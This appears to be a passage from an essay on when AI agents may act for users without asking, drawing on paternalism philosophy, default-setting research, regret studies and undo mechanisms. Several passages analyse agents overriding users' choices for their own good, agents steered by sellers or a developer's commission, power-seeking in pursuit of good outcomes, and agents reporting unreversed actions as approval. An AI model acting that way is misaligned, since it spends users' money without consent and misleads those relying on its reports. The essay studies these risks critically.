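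### "She would have agreed"

The agent's defenders may say instead that the traveller would have agreed if someone could have asked her. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, and Dworkin bases much of his theory on it. He suggests thinking of some paternalistic laws as insurance policies. We know we are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or distraught, so it would be rational to agree in advance that others may protect us from certain mistakes.

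This reasoning can help justify a general policy. A developer might ask what terms sensible travellers would accept from an agent if they didn't yet know which of them would sleep through a storm. Most would probably accept a free hold on a seat, and few would accept a non-refundable $900 fare. The reasoning can also guide someone who has to act and can't ask. When doctors treat an unconscious patient, what she would have wanted helps them choose the treatment, but it is acceptable for them to decide only because she needs treatment and can't answer.

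Hypothetical consent is not consent. A person who consents does something that changes what others may do to her, and she can attach conditions or change her mind. A man who would gladly lend his friend $50 hasn't yet lent it, so the friend may not take it from his wallet. Being certain of the answer doesn't excuse the friend from asking, since asking would be so easy. Under OpenAI's revised rules, GPT likewise should not treat a predicted decision as one the user has made.

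Dworkin warns that an argument about what rational people would accept may really be a disagreement about values. His own example shows how easily this can happen. He is inclined to call a man irrational for driving without a seat belt when the man knows the risks but finds fastening it too much trouble. An agent could similarly reason that a fully rational traveller would stay in bed with her fever, and then cancel the trip in her name. Dworkin rejects older theories on which interfering with people merely carries out their "real will", because he sees nothing to gain from disguising the interference. It is safer for the agent to consider what the traveller, with her own priorities, would say if it rang her now and told her about the storm.

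He also proposes two safeguards for paternalistic laws, and both suit an agent. Those who want to interfere must show what harm they expect and how probable it is, and they must use the least restrictive means available, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. An agent that bought a seat without first trying to phone the user would violate the second safeguard.

Dworkin needed hypothetical consent because no government can get every citizen's agreement to every law. A personal agent has only one user, so it can ask for her consent when she sets it up. If nearly everyone would agree to refundable holds, nearly everyone will say yes when asked, and asking will also identify the users who object.

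### Whose benefit?

Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires that the interference be *only* for the person's own good. If an agent books a flight for a user because its developer earns a commission, the booking is not paternalistic, but it is worse, because it can't be defended as being for the user's benefit. Motives are often mixed, and a computer program may not have motives in the ordinary sense, so it is more useful to ask what the developer trained the agent to achieve and who pays the developer.

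A developer can influence what counts as the user's benefit without being dishonest. If it measures time saved but not money spent, its agent will learn to spend users' money to save them time, and the developer can truthfully report that users benefit by its measure. Other companies also have an interest in influencing the agent. In tests with simulated users, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that an outside seller can turn an otherwise benign agent towards promoting the seller's product.

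A conflict of interest gives the traveller less reason to take the agent's word that a booking is good, though the flight that earns the commission may also be the only one left. If the agent only suggests the flight, she can compare it with others before paying, rather than after the agent has bought it. The conflict therefore counts more heavily against acting than against suggesting, although an agent can also serve its maker by staying silent, for example by not mentioning the train when its maker sells plane tickets.

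### The case for taking the initiative

Arneson thinks philosophers have made too much of voluntary choice. He calls it a tool that works in some circumstances, because someone who deliberates little can live very well through luck, while someone who always chooses carefully can still meet with disaster. People also differ, through no fault of their own, in how good they are at choosing. He concludes that hard paternalism is sometimes acceptable and even required, but not that it is generally good policy. His reasoning might support an agent that stopped a sober, well-informed man from betting his life savings on a football match, while Feinberg's would not.

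An agent would struggle to use this argument because it would have to recognise the rare cases in which someone's informed choice is a terrible mistake, and unusual people are the hardest to predict. It may have trouble telling the heart patient who keeps working from the man who bets his savings.

A more modest argument for initiative doesn't require the agent to overrule anyone. Doing nothing also has consequences, and people would think badly of a house-sitter who let a burst pipe flood the kitchen because the owner had left no instructions about it. Stopping the leak wouldn't override the owner's decision, because she never made one. Many of the favours an agent might do are similar, and for these the risk of making a mistake or spending the user's money without permission is a stronger objection than respect for her choices.

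Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for initiative on different grounds. It says AI systems should take some actions that benefit people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. It compares them to a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash, or a city planner who raises concerns about flooding without being asked. Forethought expects the combined benefits of many such acts to be enormous as AI systems take on more of society's work.

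This argument is about benefit to society, so it doesn't show that an agent may interfere with a user for her own good. Mill's principle allows stopping people from harming others, but the traveller doesn't threaten anyone else by sleeping through a storm. Also, in most of Forethought's examples, people make suggestions and leave the decision to others. The planner proposes better drainage but doesn't redirect the budget to pay for it, and a financial adviser suggests leaving money to charity but doesn't rewrite the client's will.

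Forethought recognises that AI companies could use such a policy to impose their own values or gain influence. It recommends that they limit their systems to uncontroversial kinds of help and publish what those are. Its suggested test for what is uncontroversial is what users as a whole would want from AI systems, including when other people are using them. This is hypothetical consent again, which is more convincing for a public matter such as flood safety than for one woman's travel plans. Even if nearly everyone agrees that a speaker with a fever should stay at home, that doesn't give anyone authority over her trip.

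Forethought's advice on how to build such systems applies more directly to personal agents. To reduce the risk that an AI system seizes power in pursuit of some good outcome, Forethought prefers simple habits, such as pointing out large risks, to broad goals, and would rank these habits below rules against deception. If an agent's goal was to maximise the traveller's welfare, it would have a reason to work around her whenever she seemed to be choosing badly. An agent with a habit of pointing out large risks would tell her about the storm, but wouldn't have that reason to cancel her trip.

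## What do default settings show about choosing for other people?

For decades, economists and psychologists have studied defaults, such as a booking that goes ahead unless the traveller objects. Their studies often involved people's real savings. The results help show how often people keep what someone else has arranged for them, and whether keeping it means they wanted it.

### Automatic enrolment in pension plans

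Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement plan that employees pay into from their wages and that employers often add to. Employees traditionally had to sign up. Under *automatic enrolment*, the employer signs up each new employee unless she opts out. In an influential 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees who joined a company before and after it adopted automatic enrolment. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 86% of new employees joined the plan under automatic enrolment, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Madrian and Shea also found that many people kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination.

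Some employees who didn't sign up for a retirement plan were just slow to do so. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2005), in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, studied firms where automatic enrolment kept participation above 85% however long employees had worked there. Without it, 26% to 43% had joined after six months and 57% to 69% after three years.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) later measured how much more people end up saving under automatic policies. They compared 62,430 employees whom nine firms hired in the year after introducing these policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Some firms used automatic enrolment, some used *auto-escalation*, which raises an employee's contributions over time unless she opts out, and some used both. If the researchers had extrapolated from employees' first year, using the assumptions of earlier research,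 they would have estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. When they accounted for what employees did later, the increase was only 0.6% of income.

Much of the difference arose because employees without the automatic policies raised their own contributions and partly caught up. Many employees also left before they could keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. Auto-escalation was less popular than earlier studies had suggested. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase and 29% accepted the third.

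Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance was about 60% in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. But when Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance that high, their estimate of the two policies' combined effect rose only from 0.8% to 1.1% of income. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, Munnell interprets the researchers as saying that automatic features still help and do little harm, but help much less than the researchers once thought.

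An agent's unrequested actions could seem more helpful than they are for the same reasons. Suppose it moves $200 into a user's savings account and she leaves the money there for a month. If she would have moved it herself later, or if she later withdraws it, the agent has helped her less than the first month suggests.

### How strong are defaults?

Pension plans are only one use of defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out default, where people get an option unless they refuse it, with an opt-in default, where they get it only if they agree. The average effect of the opt-out default was 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, it raised the share of people who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points.

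The effect varied greatly. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that closely resembles an agent booking something unasked. In a study of colonoscopies, some patients received an appointment by post with a fixed date and time, while others had to arrange their own. Attendance was 63% among those who arranged their own and 22% lower among those with a fixed appointment. Perhaps people who pick a time pick one they can manage, or feel more committed to it.

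Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the published averages, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 440 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone, it originally reported 0.62. Two groups then reanalysed the data to allow for unpublished failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated an average of 0.04, and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reported figures between −0.01 and 0.08.

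Such corrections rely on guesses about what is missing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided most of this guesswork by obtaining the full record of 126 trials from two organisations that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. This is good evidence that the published literature overstates the effect of nudges in general.

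It is weaker evidence against defaults in particular. Maier and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether the group of nudges that includes defaults works, with an estimated effect size of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues were pessimistic about nudges but made an exception for defaults, citing the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were underreported, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

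Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the near-zero averages. Both corrections assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If its centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The corrections therefore imply that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. The published results can't show which explanation is right.

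The pension findings don't depend on this dispute, because they come from the records of large groups of employees rather than an average of published experiments. But neither 27 points nor zero is a safe forecast for a new default. Szaszi and colleagues cite one default experiment that was repeated with 11 groups of participants, and its effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations.

### Why people leave defaults in place

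Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may read it as advice from whoever set it. They may also treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. If the traveller woke to find a new seat booked, all three could apply. Cancelling would take time she doesn't have, she might assume the agent knew something she didn't, and she might already think of the new flight as hers.

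Two trained raters judged how strongly each explanation applied in each study. Defaults had larger effects where they seemed like advice or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no clear difference, but few of the studies made opting out hard. Governments sometimes make it hard, as Chile once did by replacing a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

People can keep a default for any of these reasons without wanting it. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment on donation in which 82% of participants ended up as donors when donating was the default, and 42% did when it was not. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. Since only 21% refused when they had to answer, many of the 58% who did not become donors in the second group would probably have agreed if asked. The result in the first group was close to what people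 chose when asked, but nobody could have known that without asking some people directly.

An agent that learns from whether users undo its actions will make the same mistake of treating inaction as approval. Suppose it does a favour for 100 users, of whom 60 want it and 40 don't, and only 12 of those 40 reverse it. The agent might report 88% approval, although 28 of the 88 users who left the favour in place never wanted it. Some may not even have noticed it. A reversal is much better evidence of what a user wants, because it takes effort. The agent should therefore record "not reversed" separately from "approved", and ask some users before it treats a favour as welcome.

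### When to set a default and when to require a choice

Employers can avoid deciding for new employees by requiring each of them to say yes or no, which economists call an *active decision*. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) found that requiring a choice about 401(k) plans raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving people to sign up. They also found that it produced within three months a pattern of saving that would otherwise have taken thirty months to emerge.

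They also worked out in theory that active decisions are best when people strongly tend to procrastinate and differ widely in what they want, while poor financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment.

As a simplified example, suppose a company has 100 new employees, and deciding about the pension costs each of them $10 worth of time and worry. Requiring everyone to decide costs $1,000. If the company instead sets a default that suits 80 of them, the other 20 each lose $5 a month until they switch, and switching costs them the same $10. If they switch after a month, the default costs $300 in total. If they wait a year, it costs $1,400, and the company should have required a choice. But if the default had suited 95 people, a year's delay by the other five would have cost only $350.

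Financial knowledge matters because people who have to choose may choose badly. If ten of the 100 employees would each lose $100 by choosing badly, requiring a choice costs $2,000 in total, and the default is better even with a year's delay. In a 2005 draft, Carroll and colleagues add that the argument for requiring a choice is stronger when people don't foresee their own procrastination. For example, an employee may expect every week for a year that she will change her pension the next week.

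Choi and colleagues showed in earlier work that a default far from what someone wants can leave her better off than a closer one, because it pushes her to stop postponing and choose. A default that is only slightly wrong may last for years. So users are likely to catch an agent's glaring mistakes while its small, repeated ones accumulate, such as booking hotels that cost $15 a night more than the traveller would have paid.

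The theory gives designers a reason to set defaults for some of an agent's actions and make users choose for others. Nearly every traveller wants to know that her flight has been cancelled, so a warning is a sensible default. Travellers differ widely in what they would pay for a replacement seat, and most will never look for the setting, so the designer should make them choose a limit. They have to choose it in advance, because they may be asleep when the flight is cancelled.

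### Personalised defaults

A *personalised default* depends on what the person setting it knows about the individual. If it worked well enough, each person would start with the option she would have picked. Whoever sets the default would no longer have to choose between using a single default that suits some people badly and bothering everyone with a question.

Choi and colleagues suggest two simple pension defaults. One ties automatic increases to something like an employee's age, so that her contributions don't restart at the lowest rate whenever she changes jobs. The other carries over the contribution rate from her last job to the next. The second has an advantage over a forecast because it can continue a decision she made herself. An agent does something similar when it books an aisle seat because the traveller has picked one on twenty earlier flights.

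The value of a default based on a guess depends on how often the guess is right. Suppose half of a company's employees would be best off saving 3% of their pay and the other half 9%. A uniform default of 6% is wrong by three points for everyone. A personalised default is right when the prediction is correct and wrong by six points when it isn't, so its average error is smaller if more than half of the predictions are correct. But large errors often do disproportionate harm. If being six points off is four times as bad as being three points off, personalising helps only when more than 75% of the predictions are correct. The digital twins described earlier were hardly more accurate with 500 answers about a person than with none, which is discouraging for defaults that rely on such predictions.

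Personalising defaults may also make mistakes harder to correct. People are more likely to keep a default when they take it as advice, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them. A user who believes her agent knows her well may therefore check its choices less carefully than she would a standard setting.

Most of the evidence on defaults doesn't show whether personalising them works. The 58 datasets in the 2019 meta-analysis compare opting out with opting in, not a tailored default with a uniform one, and Choi and colleagues propose their two ideas without having tried them as policies. The colonoscopy study is slightly more relevant because each patient received a particular date and time, but the appointments were not based on a prediction of what would suit them. A useful field trial would randomly assign people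 to a uniform default, a personalised default or a required choice, then compare how well off they were a year later, as well as how many had kept what they were given.

### Defaults and actions already taken

Even good evidence for personalised defaults would apply only partly to an agent that acts unasked, because employers normally announce automatic enrolment and let employees opt out before they pay anything. Undoing a completed booking may take more effort than opting out in advance, so the traveller may be more likely to put up with it. But a $250 charge on her card is easier to notice than a small deduction from every pay packet. The pension studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

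Uniform defaults are also easier for other people to check. When a company enrols thousands of employees at the same contribution rate, the employees can compare their experiences, and economists can discover years later that the policy raised saving much less than they had thought. But if an agent makes a different choice for each user, the traveller may be the only person who ever sees what it did for her, and she can't see what would have happened if it had left her booking alone.

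## Do people regret what was done for them, and does being able to undo it help?

The traveller may keep the seat her agent bought and still regret that it bought one. Her regret would be part of the harm from the mistake, and it may depend on whether the agent acted or did nothing. Psychologists have mostly studied how people regret their own choices, and have done less work on choices somebody else made for them.

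### Action and inaction

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B, and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with company B. Feldman reports in *What is normal?* that 92% of 138 people thought George would feel more regret. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this is because George can easily imagine having left his shares alone, while Paul has to imagine doing something he never did.

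Researchers have replicated this *action effect* many times, but it depends on what people consider normal. Feldman asked 231 students about two football coaches who both lose a match, one after replacing three players and the other after changing nothing. When the coaches lived in a society that valued activity, and had both lost their previous game 4–0, the students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. Feldman also cites research in which people expected goalkeepers to act, and goalkeepers regretted standing still more than acting. If an agent's maker advertises it as taking the initiative, users may likewise expect it to act. They might then regret a flight it failed to rebook more than one it rebooked wrongly.

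The effect also depends on how researchers ask the question. Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?* describes seven experiments in which Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi let people answer that both characters would feel the same. Most people usually chose that answer. This weakens the evidence that people expect others to regret actions more than inaction, though we can't infer from it what George himself would feel.

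### Regret after a week and after a lifetime

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994) that people regret mistaken actions more at first but inaction more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, which was worse, the thing they most regretted doing or the thing they most regretted not doing. For *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023), Richardson and Gilovich put nearly the same question to 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum. The table shows how many people regretted the inaction more.

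| Study | Regrets from the last few days or week | Regrets from life so far |
|---|---|---|
| 32 people in Ithaca | 47% | 84% |
| 2,600 museum visitors | 42% | 49% |

People in both studies regretted inaction more when they looked back over a lifetime, but the shift was 37 percentage points in Ithaca and only seven in the museum. Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication. They suggest the museum shift was smaller because many of the visitors were children, who have not had long to miss opportunities.

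Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the 1994 studies online with 988 people. Three showed the original pattern with smaller effects, but the one Richardson and Gilovich later ran at the museum showed no clear pattern. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* found that people have more regrets about inaction, but their regrets about actions are slightly more intense, with no sign that this changes over time. Kahneman objected that old regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. He and his opponents tested this together in *Varieties of regret* and found that regrets about actions tend to involve "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inaction can be wistful but can also involve despair.

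This evidence is too weak for an agent to predict which mistake a particular user would regret more in ten years, but it gives developers a reason not to rely on complaints made the next morning. The traveller will be angry at once about a connection she didn't want, but she may not think much about a missed talk until she sees how the talk helped somebody else's career.

### Omission bias

People also tend to judge someone more harshly for causing harm by acting than for allowing the same harm by doing nothing. This is called *omission bias*. In a well-known scenario from 1991, a tennis player called John has dinner with Ivan, a stronger player, the night before they meet in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Ivan orders it.

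Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, gave 313 people this story and another about a dishonest witness. Each person read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare acting with staying silent. People still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful silence, by nearly half a standard deviation, and held the person who acted more responsible. But they expected slightly more regret from the person who stayed silent, so the mistake people blame more isn't always the one they expect to cause more regret.

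*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average bias of 0.45 standard deviations (plausible range 0.14 to 0.77). The bias was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. Critics such as Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb have argued that the evidence for a general bias is weak, partly because much of it comes from questions about vaccinating children, about which people may have fixed beliefs.

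The vaccination example still helps us ask whether omission bias justifies doing nothing. Suppose a vaccine kills five children in every 10,000, and the illness it prevents would kill ten. A parent may refuse it because she couldn't bear to have caused her child's death, but refusing doubles her child's risk of dying. Similarly, an agent that lets the last seat go because nobody blames an agent for doing nothing is protecting itself or its maker instead of the traveller.

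The agent may have reasons not to buy the seat that don't depend on omission bias, such as lacking the traveller's permission to spend her money. We could separate the effect of permission from that of bias by imagining that she had allowed the agent either to buy the seat or to leave it. If the agent still preferred to leave it, even though buying was better for her on every estimate, that preference would be hard to defend.

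Being harmed by an agent's action may be more upsetting than losing the same amount through its inaction, and that distress is part of the user's welfare. The agent can count it as part of the loss. If distress raised the loss from an unwanted seat from $250 to $375, she would have to be at least 48% likely to want the seat, rather than 38%, for buying it to be better than doing nothing. That could change the decision in close cases, but it doesn't justify doing nothing when she is 90% likely to want the seat.

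Omission bias mainly predicts who will get the blame, and this may influence developers. Users can see a wrong purchase on their card statement, but they have no record of a purchase the agent should have made. A company that wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason to make its agent act less often without being asked, even where users would be better off if it acted more.

Models may also have this bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the models tested favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Both biases probably came from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. An agent that leans towards "no" could give that answer both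 when it asks itself whether to rebook the traveller and when it asks whether to leave her booking as it is. Developers can check for this by asking the question both ways.

### When someone else decides

In these studies people mostly judged someone who had made a choice, whereas the traveller was asleep when hers was made. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents or couples whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents.

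The American parents often spoke of guilt, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most expressed less distress. Some American parents wished they had been spared the decision but were also glad to have taken part. Some French parents were relieved not to have decided but also resented being left out. Parents in both countries wanted the doctors to keep them informed.

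Nineteen interviews can't show that choosing caused the guilt. The French and American hospitals also differed in how much doctors told parents and how often the staff changed, and the two countries may differ in how much people trust doctors. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which American students imagined being the parents of a very ill baby called Julie.

In the first experiment, students rated their negative feelings on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who chose to withdraw treatment averaged 7.35. The average was 6.61 when doctors explained both options and then decided to withdraw treatment, and 7.53 when doctors decided without mentioning that treatment could continue. Being spared the choice therefore helped only the students who knew the alternative. Those who chose felt worse than this informed group, even though they were more confident that the decision was right.

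In the second experiment, the doctors decided to continue treatment, which most of the students who had to choose (the choosers) had not wanted. The choosers still felt worse on average than the other students, whichever treatment they preferred. In the third, some of the doctors said withdrawing treatment was the only sensible course. The choosers then felt no worse than the others, perhaps because they no longer felt responsible for the outcome. Throughout, the choosers disliked having to choose, but they were less willing to give the choice to the doctors than the other students were to take it over.

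The participants were students imagining a tragedy, and most errands involve nothing like it. An agent that books a hotel for someone doesn't spare her any guilt. The French parents also knew that doctors made such decisions, and the doctors had the training and recognised authority to do so. The study is therefore better evidence for letting people hand over painful decisions than for taking decisions from them unasked. The third experiment suggests that an agent could take a gentler approach by clearly recommending one course, so that the user still decides but feels less burdened by the decision.

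In earlier research on everyday choices, summarised by Botti and colleagues, people who chose for themselves felt more responsible for the result, and so felt better about good results and worse about bad ones. People wanted to choose even when choosing made them less happy. But when they had no useful information for telling the options apart, they were equally satisfied whether or not they had chosen. A traveller therefore loses very little when an agent picks between two identical aisle seats for her. She might lose more if it picks the restaurant for her wedding anniversary, because she would probably enjoy the dinner more if she had chosen the place.

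People can also find a setback easier to bear when they made the choice themselves. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) reports nine studies in which people who had made a choice for a good reason regretted a temporary bad result less than people who had no part in the decision. For example, an investor who picked a share can tell herself that its price will recover. The advantage shrank when the bad result was final. If the traveller's new flight is an hour late, she may mind the delay more because she had no reason of her own for taking it.

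The agent can at least tell the traveller its reasons, and the experiment about Julie suggests that it should include the alternatives. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues found in *What You See is What You Regret* that highlighting some of people's options increased their regret, but that the regret was weaker when more options were highlighted. Showing the traveller several flights the agent considered may therefore cause her less regret than showing her only the best flight she missed.

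### Choices that people can change

Being able to cancel the booking might not make her happier with it. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) found that people can be less satisfied with decisions they are able to change. In one study, photography students chose which of two prints to keep. Those who could still swap prints over the next few days ended up liking theirs less than those whose choice was final, and people didn't foresee this. The usual explanation is that people look for the good in something they are stuck with, but keep comparing their options while they still have a choice.

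The finding needs more caution than the action effect because it doesn't seem to have had a large direct replication. It also comes from people choosing between prints they had made themselves, so even those who liked their print slightly less still had one they wanted. The traveller, however, could be stuck with a seat she never wanted, and reversibility protects her from that.

Suppose being able to cancel leaves her with doubts that are as bad as losing $5. If there is a 10% chance that she doesn't want the seat, and cancelling reduces her loss from $250 to $20, the right to cancel is worth $23 on average, provided she notices the purchase in time. That is much more than the $5 of doubt. If the chance of a mistake were only 1%, the right would be worth $2.30, and a final booking might suit her better. So Gilbert and Ebert's finding could matter for small purchases that the agent almost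 never gets wrong, though mistakes also do the least harm there.

An agent can reduce her doubts while still letting her cancel. It can tell her once that she has until noon to cancel, and not mention it again. Reminding her every hour that other flights are available would keep her comparing them.

### What it takes to undo an action

Some of an agent's actions are much easier to undo than others. The table compares five actions, including whether the user will notice that anything needs undoing.

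| Action | Cost of undoing it | How complete | Deadline | Who can undo it | Will the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving an email | A few seconds | The email comes back unchanged | Usually none | The user or the agent | Often not, because it just leaves the inbox |
| Deleting an email | A few seconds at first | Complete until the service erases it | Often about a month | The user or the agent | Often not |
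| Sending an email | An apology or correction | Poor once somebody has read it | A few seconds, if the program delays sending | Nobody can make the recipient forget it | Perhaps when a reply arrives |
| Buying a refundable fare | Some time, perhaps a fee | Nearly complete, though the refund may be slow | The airline's refund deadline | The user or the agent, through the airline | When she sees the ticket or the charge |
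| Disclosing a secret | No payment is enough | None | Already too late | Nobody | Perhaps only when someone mentions it |

Archiving seems harmless on every count except the last, but that one can be enough to cause damage. If the agent archives a letter from the traveller's landlord that needs an answer by Friday, she can restore it the following Monday, but the deadline will have passed. A refundable fare is harder to undo, but she is more likely to notice it. An agent therefore shouldn't average these features into a single score, since one bad feature can make the others irrelevant.

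Some arrangements can be undone without the person noticing them. If an airline holds a seat without payment until noon and then releases it, the traveller is back where she started without doing anything. An agent that has bought a refundable fare could do the same by cancelling it shortly before the refund deadline unless she has said she wants it. That protects her from paying for a seat she doesn't want, but if she oversleeps, she could lose a seat she meant to keep.

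*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have a full record of how things were before, the user or agent must be able to put them back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Archiving an email normally meets all three. Sending an email meets the first, since the agent has a full record of what it wrote, but fails the third as soon as someone else receives it.

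Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes, and suggest how freely an agent may take each kind:

- *No effect*, such as reading a weather forecast. The agent can go ahead.
- *Restorable*, such as archiving. It can act and then tell the user.
- *Compensable*, such as a refundable fare, where a known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost. It should ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved.
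- *Hard to recover*, where undoing the action needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. It should ask every time.
- *Irreversible*, such as telling a secret. It should never do this by itself, though the user may tell it to.

They don't treat being able to undo an action as a substitute for permission or for judging how serious a mistake would be. An agent that reorganised all the traveller's files could probably restore them, but she might spend the morning before her talk looking for her slides.

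### Undo mechanisms for agents

Software for undoing an agent's actions remains rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember things over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back what an agent had done. That count includes restoring an agent's memory, repairing a half-finished task, and reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ways to reverse outside effects were rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that restoring memory is easier because developers can always remove information from an agent's working memory, while whether they can reverse a change in the world depends on what the agent did.

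Some researchers have borrowed methods from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if something fails. If it had booked a flight and then a hotel, it might cancel the hotel first and then the flight. Another system, STRATUS, has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. POLAR itself estimates how reversible an action is before the agent takes it, and blocks actions that score too low.

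Waghmare and Sufi tested several kinds of undo and found that restoring an earlier version can destroy work done since. In one test, a program edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the program then restored its saved copy of the original, which erased the second writer's changes every time. If an agent tidied the traveller's slides overnight and she added three new ones at breakfast, a simple undo at the airport could delete all three. A more careful method removed only the program's edit and kept the later work, or left the file alone when both edits affected the same line.

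Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A "reopen closed tab" command therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can close a tab without losing the user's text.

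Labels have the same weakness. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 115 as irreversible. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with help from an AI. The reviewer's rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was more severe in 67 of the other 73. They don't treat this single review as a measure of accuracy, but it suggests that an agent should be wary of a label that calls an action easy to undo.

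Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state can also lead it to repeat an action. If a developer returns a travel-booking agent to its state from before it bought a seat, the airline still has the traveller's money, but the agent no longer remembers the purchase and may buy the seat again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't simply repeat them.

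## How do users react when an assistant acts unasked?

A user may object to an agent acting without her even if it can undo everything it did overnight. Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 people responded to AI assistants that took more or less initiative in 23 everyday scenarios in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*. People broadly accepted "soft paternalism", which here seems to mean gentle steering and support rather than Feinberg's narrower idea of stopping involuntary choices. But they consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even in some cases where they didn't think the action reduced their autonomy.

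People who resisted the assistant even though it didn't reduce their autonomy may have had other reasons, such as expecting it to make mistakes or not wanting a company's software to spend their money. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that users who say they feel in control would welcome an agent that acts without asking.

A user's opinion may also differ from her behaviour, and neither shows whether she benefited. The traveller might tell a researcher that no agent should ever book a flight unasked, but later keep a seat her agent bought that way. If her original flight then left on time, she would have gained nothing from the purchase.

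### What people say they would accept

Some people dislike unrequested help even when it is good. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 571 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation with an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version of the scenario, the workers asked the add-on for help. In another, it popped up and offered help, and in a third, it had already made a draft. The workers then rated how much the add-on made them doubt their competence, which Harari and Amir call *self-threat*, and whether they would accept its help and use it again.

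| What happened in the story | Self-threat | Willingness to accept the help | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker asked for help | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 |
| The AI offered help | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 |
| The AI had already made a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 |

Unrequested help raised self-threat by about 0.3 standard deviations, with no clear difference between an AI that offered first and one that went ahead without asking. The effect was small, as the story people read explained only about 2% of the variation.

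Asking first may still matter when an AI acts rather than assists, in Tang and colleagues' terms. Here the AI only assisted, because the worker could delete the draft. The result might have been different if the AI had emailed the draft to the client.

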